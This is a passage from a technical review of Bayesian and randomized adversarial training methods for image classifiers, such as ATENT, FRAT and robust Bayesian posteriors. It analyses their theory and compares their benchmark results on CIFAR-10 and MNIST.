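One experiment used much more noise to prepare a network for randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The vote makes it possible to prove that no perturbation below a certain length changes the answer. With a noise level of 0.12 and h = 0.02, the inverse temperature is about 2.8, close to the stated value. The resulting ResNet-20 had a certified accuracy of 55.41% at 2/255, compared with 58.1% for the same network trained with TRADES. In a separate test with the same noise level, ATENT had an accuracy of 64.53% under ten-step PGD, compared with 61.03% for smoothed TRADES.

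Jagatap and colleagues also used ATENT's sampler to attack their CIFAR-10 network. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy was 59.69% under this attack and 57.23% under PGD with the same number of steps. At 12/255 the gap was wider, 47.53% against 39.37%. PGD was stronger at all four budgets they tried, although they call the two attacks similar in strength.

The 2022 journal version of *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* has the same results and still tests only against PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest harmful perturbation, although AutoAttack was already available. ATENT's lead over TRADES on CIFAR-10 is much smaller than the 3.3 points by which AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of the TRADES network from Phan's group, so it is unclear which method is more robust to a strong attack.

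### A game in which both sides randomise

In Xie and colleagues' Fully Randomized Adversarial Training (FRAT), the defender has several models and draws one at random for each prediction. The attacker chooses a distribution q over perturbations of each image.

The attacker's best reply follows from the single-model case. Let μ be the defender's distribution over models, and write L_θ for the loss of model θ. The expected loss averages over both θ and δ, and the order doesn't matter, so we can average over the models first:

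L̄(δ) = E_{θ∼μ}[ L_θ(x+δ, y) ]

With a penalty of β on the divergence from uniform noise u, the attacker maximises E_q[L̄] − β·KL(q‖u). This is the problem from the entropy identity with L̄ in place of L. The unique solution is

π(δ) ∝ exp( γ·L̄(δ) ), with γ = 1/β

For a finite set of models with probabilities w_j, this density is a product of factors exp(γ·w_j·L_j). A perturbation that moderately raises every model's loss can therefore get more weight than one that greatly raises the loss of a single model.

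*Attacking Bayes* (2024) reports that researchers who work on defences argue that an attack on a random classifier should raise the loss of the average prediction. FRAT's attacker has a slightly different target, the average of the losses. The two targets can favour different perturbations. Suppose one perturbation gives the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 under two equally likely models, and another gives 0.3 under both. The first has the higher average loss (3.5 against 1.2), but the second has the higher loss of the average prediction (1.2 against 0.8).

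### Two models and two perturbations

An attacker can randomise to stop the defender from exploiting a predictable attack. Suppose the defender can use model A or B. Perturbation a fools only A, perturbation b fools only B, and the loss is 1 when the model is fooled and 0 otherwise. If the attacker always uses a, the defender can switch to B and the loss is 0. If the attacker picks a or b with equal probability, the expected loss is 1/2 whichever model the defender uses. By the same reasoning, the defender should also pick each model with equal probability. Neither side can then gain by changing only its own strategy, so this is a mixed Nash equilibrium.

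The argument for randomising assumes that the defender can adapt to the attacker, as a model in training does. Once a random classifier is finished, its probabilities are fixed, and an attacker who knows them can do as well with a single perturbation as with any random mix, because the expected loss is linear in the attacker's probabilities. Against a defender who uses A 60% of the time, for example, always playing *a* earns 0.6, while tossing a coin earns only 0.5.

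With the entropy term, the attacker in this example plays a with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.2γ)). At γ = 10 this probability is 88% and the expected loss is 0.58, slightly less than the best reply achieves, but the attack changes gradually as the defender's probabilities change. Without the entropy term, the attacker would switch from b to a as soon as the defender's probability of using A passed 50%, and the two could keep switching in response to each other during training.

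### FRAT's algorithm and its guarantee

FRAT keeps a small set of models. In each round it draws perturbations by projected Langevin sampling, takes a gradient step on every model, and multiplies each model's weight by a factor that decreases exponentially with that model's loss. In the theory, the attacker responds to the average of the defender's past strategies, but in the image experiments it responds only to the current one, which saves memory and computation.

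Xie and colleagues measure distance from equilibrium by the total amount the two players could gain by switching to their best replies. They prove that in a continuous-time version of the algorithm, this gap shrinks with time T as 1/T, up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem assumes that the attacker's reply is exact and that the loss is smooth. The smoothness assumption excludes ReLU networks.

It also requires the models' parameters to move at a speed proportional to 1/T² in a run of length T. Their total movement is then at most proportional to 1/T, so a long run barely trains the models. The convergence comes from reweighting an infinite collection of models that already covers the whole parameter space. This is very different from FRAT, which trains two to four neural networks by gradient descent.

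A second theorem bounds the cost of the entropy term. On an ℓ∞ ball with n pixel values, and with G as the largest slope of the loss, the gap in the original game exceeds the regularised gap by at most

βn·( 1 + log(2εG/(βn)) )

provided that β ≤ ε/n. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this condition means γ must be at least about 98,000. In the earlier linear example, where FGSM raises the loss by 0.96, the bound at that temperature is 0.16. The theorem thus agrees with the earlier calculation that γ has to grow with the number of pixel values.

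### FRAT's experiments

On a toy problem with two-dimensional data and linear classifiers, FRAT had the lowest loss of six methods under attack, with its clearest lead in accuracy at large ε. The image experiments use ResNet-18 networks and the TRADES loss. They test with versions of Auto-PGD adapted to random classifiers, running 100 steps on each of two losses. One is the cross-entropy loss, and the other (DLR) ignores the overall scale of the scores. The last column counts an image as robust only if it survives both attacks. All figures are accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10:

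| Training | Clean | Cross-entropy attack | DLR attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, one model | 80.6 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 47.6 |
| Boosted training, two models | 80.6 | 53.3 | 45.2 | 45.0 |
| Earlier mixture method, four models | 79.2 | 50.4 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| FRAT, two models | 81.1 | 50.9 | 49.3 | 48.5 |
| FRAT, four models | 81.6 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 49.4 |

Boosted training looks best under the cross-entropy attack alone but does worst when the test adds the second loss. FRAT stays ahead of PGD training in both cases, by 1.8 points with four models. On CIFAR-100 its lead is 2.3 points (25.5% against 23.2%). These attacks are stronger than the plain PGD used to test ATENT, but they don't include AutoAttack's gradient-free search.

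On CIFAR-10, each training step also takes 4.4 times as long with four models as with one. The earlier mixture method does no better than a single model, so adding models does not automatically help. A comparison with four independently trained PGD networks would show how much FRAT's joint training contributes.

The Gibbs temperature probably contributes little, because the noise level in the image experiments is only 0.0001. If this is the standard deviation of the noise per step, it is 0.3% of an ε of 8/255. If it is the constant that multiplies the noise in the printed update, the effective inverse temperature is 100 million times the stated 1/β. Either way, the attacker behaves almost like gradient ascent on the average loss.

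### Defenders with beliefs about the attack

So far, "Bayesian" has described how an attacker picks a perturbation. The attacker samples from a Gibbs distribution and can use whatever temperature works best. A defender can instead use a probability distribution to represent uncertainty about what an attacker will do. This distribution should cover the attacks that might occur, and a real attacker need not sample from it.

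Ye and Zhu took the second approach in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018). They objected that worst-case training prepares a model for one kind of attack inside a fixed limit, and may fail against attacks beyond it. The reader's notes *Bayesian Adversarial Learning (NeurIPS 2018)* set out the two distributions in their method:

p(perturbed data | θ) ∝ exp( L − α·distance² )

p(θ | perturbed data) ∝ exp( −L )·prior(θ)

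The first density has the same form as ATENT's. The algorithm samples both the images and the weights with Langevin dynamics and averages the predictions of the sampled networks at test time.

Arce's group proved that these two conditionals are inconsistent. If a joint distribution had both, their ratio would be a function of the data times a function of θ. But dividing the first by the second leaves exp(2L), which factors this way only if the loss is a sum of one term for the data and one for the parameters. The parameters would then have no influence on which perturbations do harm. A reviewer had already raised the problem in the published NeurIPS reviews (2018), asking what distribution the sampler was supposed to reach. In the same reviews, reviewers described the gains on clothing pictures and traffic signs as slight, and one noted that the method did a little worse than its rivals at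 small ε.

Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, starts from what the two sides know. Standard adversarial training assumes that the attacker knows the model exactly and that the defender knows the attack. His defender simulates an attacker whose method is unknown:

δ ← δ + h·sign(∇L(x+δ, y)) + √(2h)·w

The defender can also randomise the step size and the number of steps, or mix several kinds of attack. A second Langevin sampler draws the network's weights to represent the attacker's uncertainty about the model. Half the training data remains unperturbed.

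At h = 0.01, the noise in this update has a standard deviation of 0.14, which is 14 times the signed step. If we add projection to a ball of radius 0.3, samples from the long-run distribution increase a linear loss by only about 10% as much as FGSM does on average, however steep the loss is. Short runs with this much noise would mostly produce random perturbations.

On MNIST, the method kept more accuracy than adversarial training under FGSM and PGD, and its advantage grew with attack strength. It also averages several sampled networks, so the experiment does not show how much of the advantage comes from averaging and how much from the noisy attacks. In a spam-filtering test, where the attacks changed words instead of pixels, Gallego Alcalá sampled only the weights. The protected neural network classified 96.0% of attacked messages correctly, while the unprotected one classified 93.7% of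 clean messages correctly. Sampling the weights can evidently help without Langevin noise in the attack.

### Robust posteriors in 2025

The 2025 framework of Arce and colleagues avoids the inconsistency in Ye and Zhu's method by placing a hidden attack between each input and its label. The model's probability for a label is then

p(y | x, θ) = E[ p(y | x+δ, θ) ]

where δ comes from the assumed attacker. These probabilities sum to 1 over the labels, so the posterior over θ is a valid one.

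The exact likelihood penalises rare, harmful perturbations only lightly. Suppose the true label has a probability of 0.99 on 90% of the draws and 0.0001 on the rest. The exact loss, which is the negative logarithm of the average probability, is 0.12, but the average loss over the draws is 0.93. For computational reasons, Arce and colleagues train on the average loss, which is an upper bound on the exact loss. This approximation probably makes the network more robust than the exact model would.

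Their most varied training method mixes several random attacks. On MNIST, it reaches 70% accuracy under 50-step PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 2, and 97% on clean images. A method that learns the attack distribution with a separate network reaches 60% under PGD. They also try to undo the attack at test time by weighting each training image by how likely the attacker was to turn it into the image received. This gives 81% accuracy under PGD but lowers clean accuracy to 89%, and the defender has to keep the whole training set.

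Jagatap's PGD-trained network reached 72.94% accuracy under 40-step PGD with restarts, on the same dataset and with the same norm and budget. The networks differ, but the comparison suggests that training on a mixture of random attacks gives slightly less robustness than multi-step PGD training.

*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) keeps the distribution over the weights θ but makes the attacker deterministic again. Its posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−L), where L is the worst-case loss summed over the training examples. This is a Gibbs distribution over θ alone, so no second conditional can conflict with it. The paper notes that the maximum could also go elsewhere in the formula, for instance around the normalising constants. These versions agree when the attack budget is zero but otherwise give different robust posteriors.
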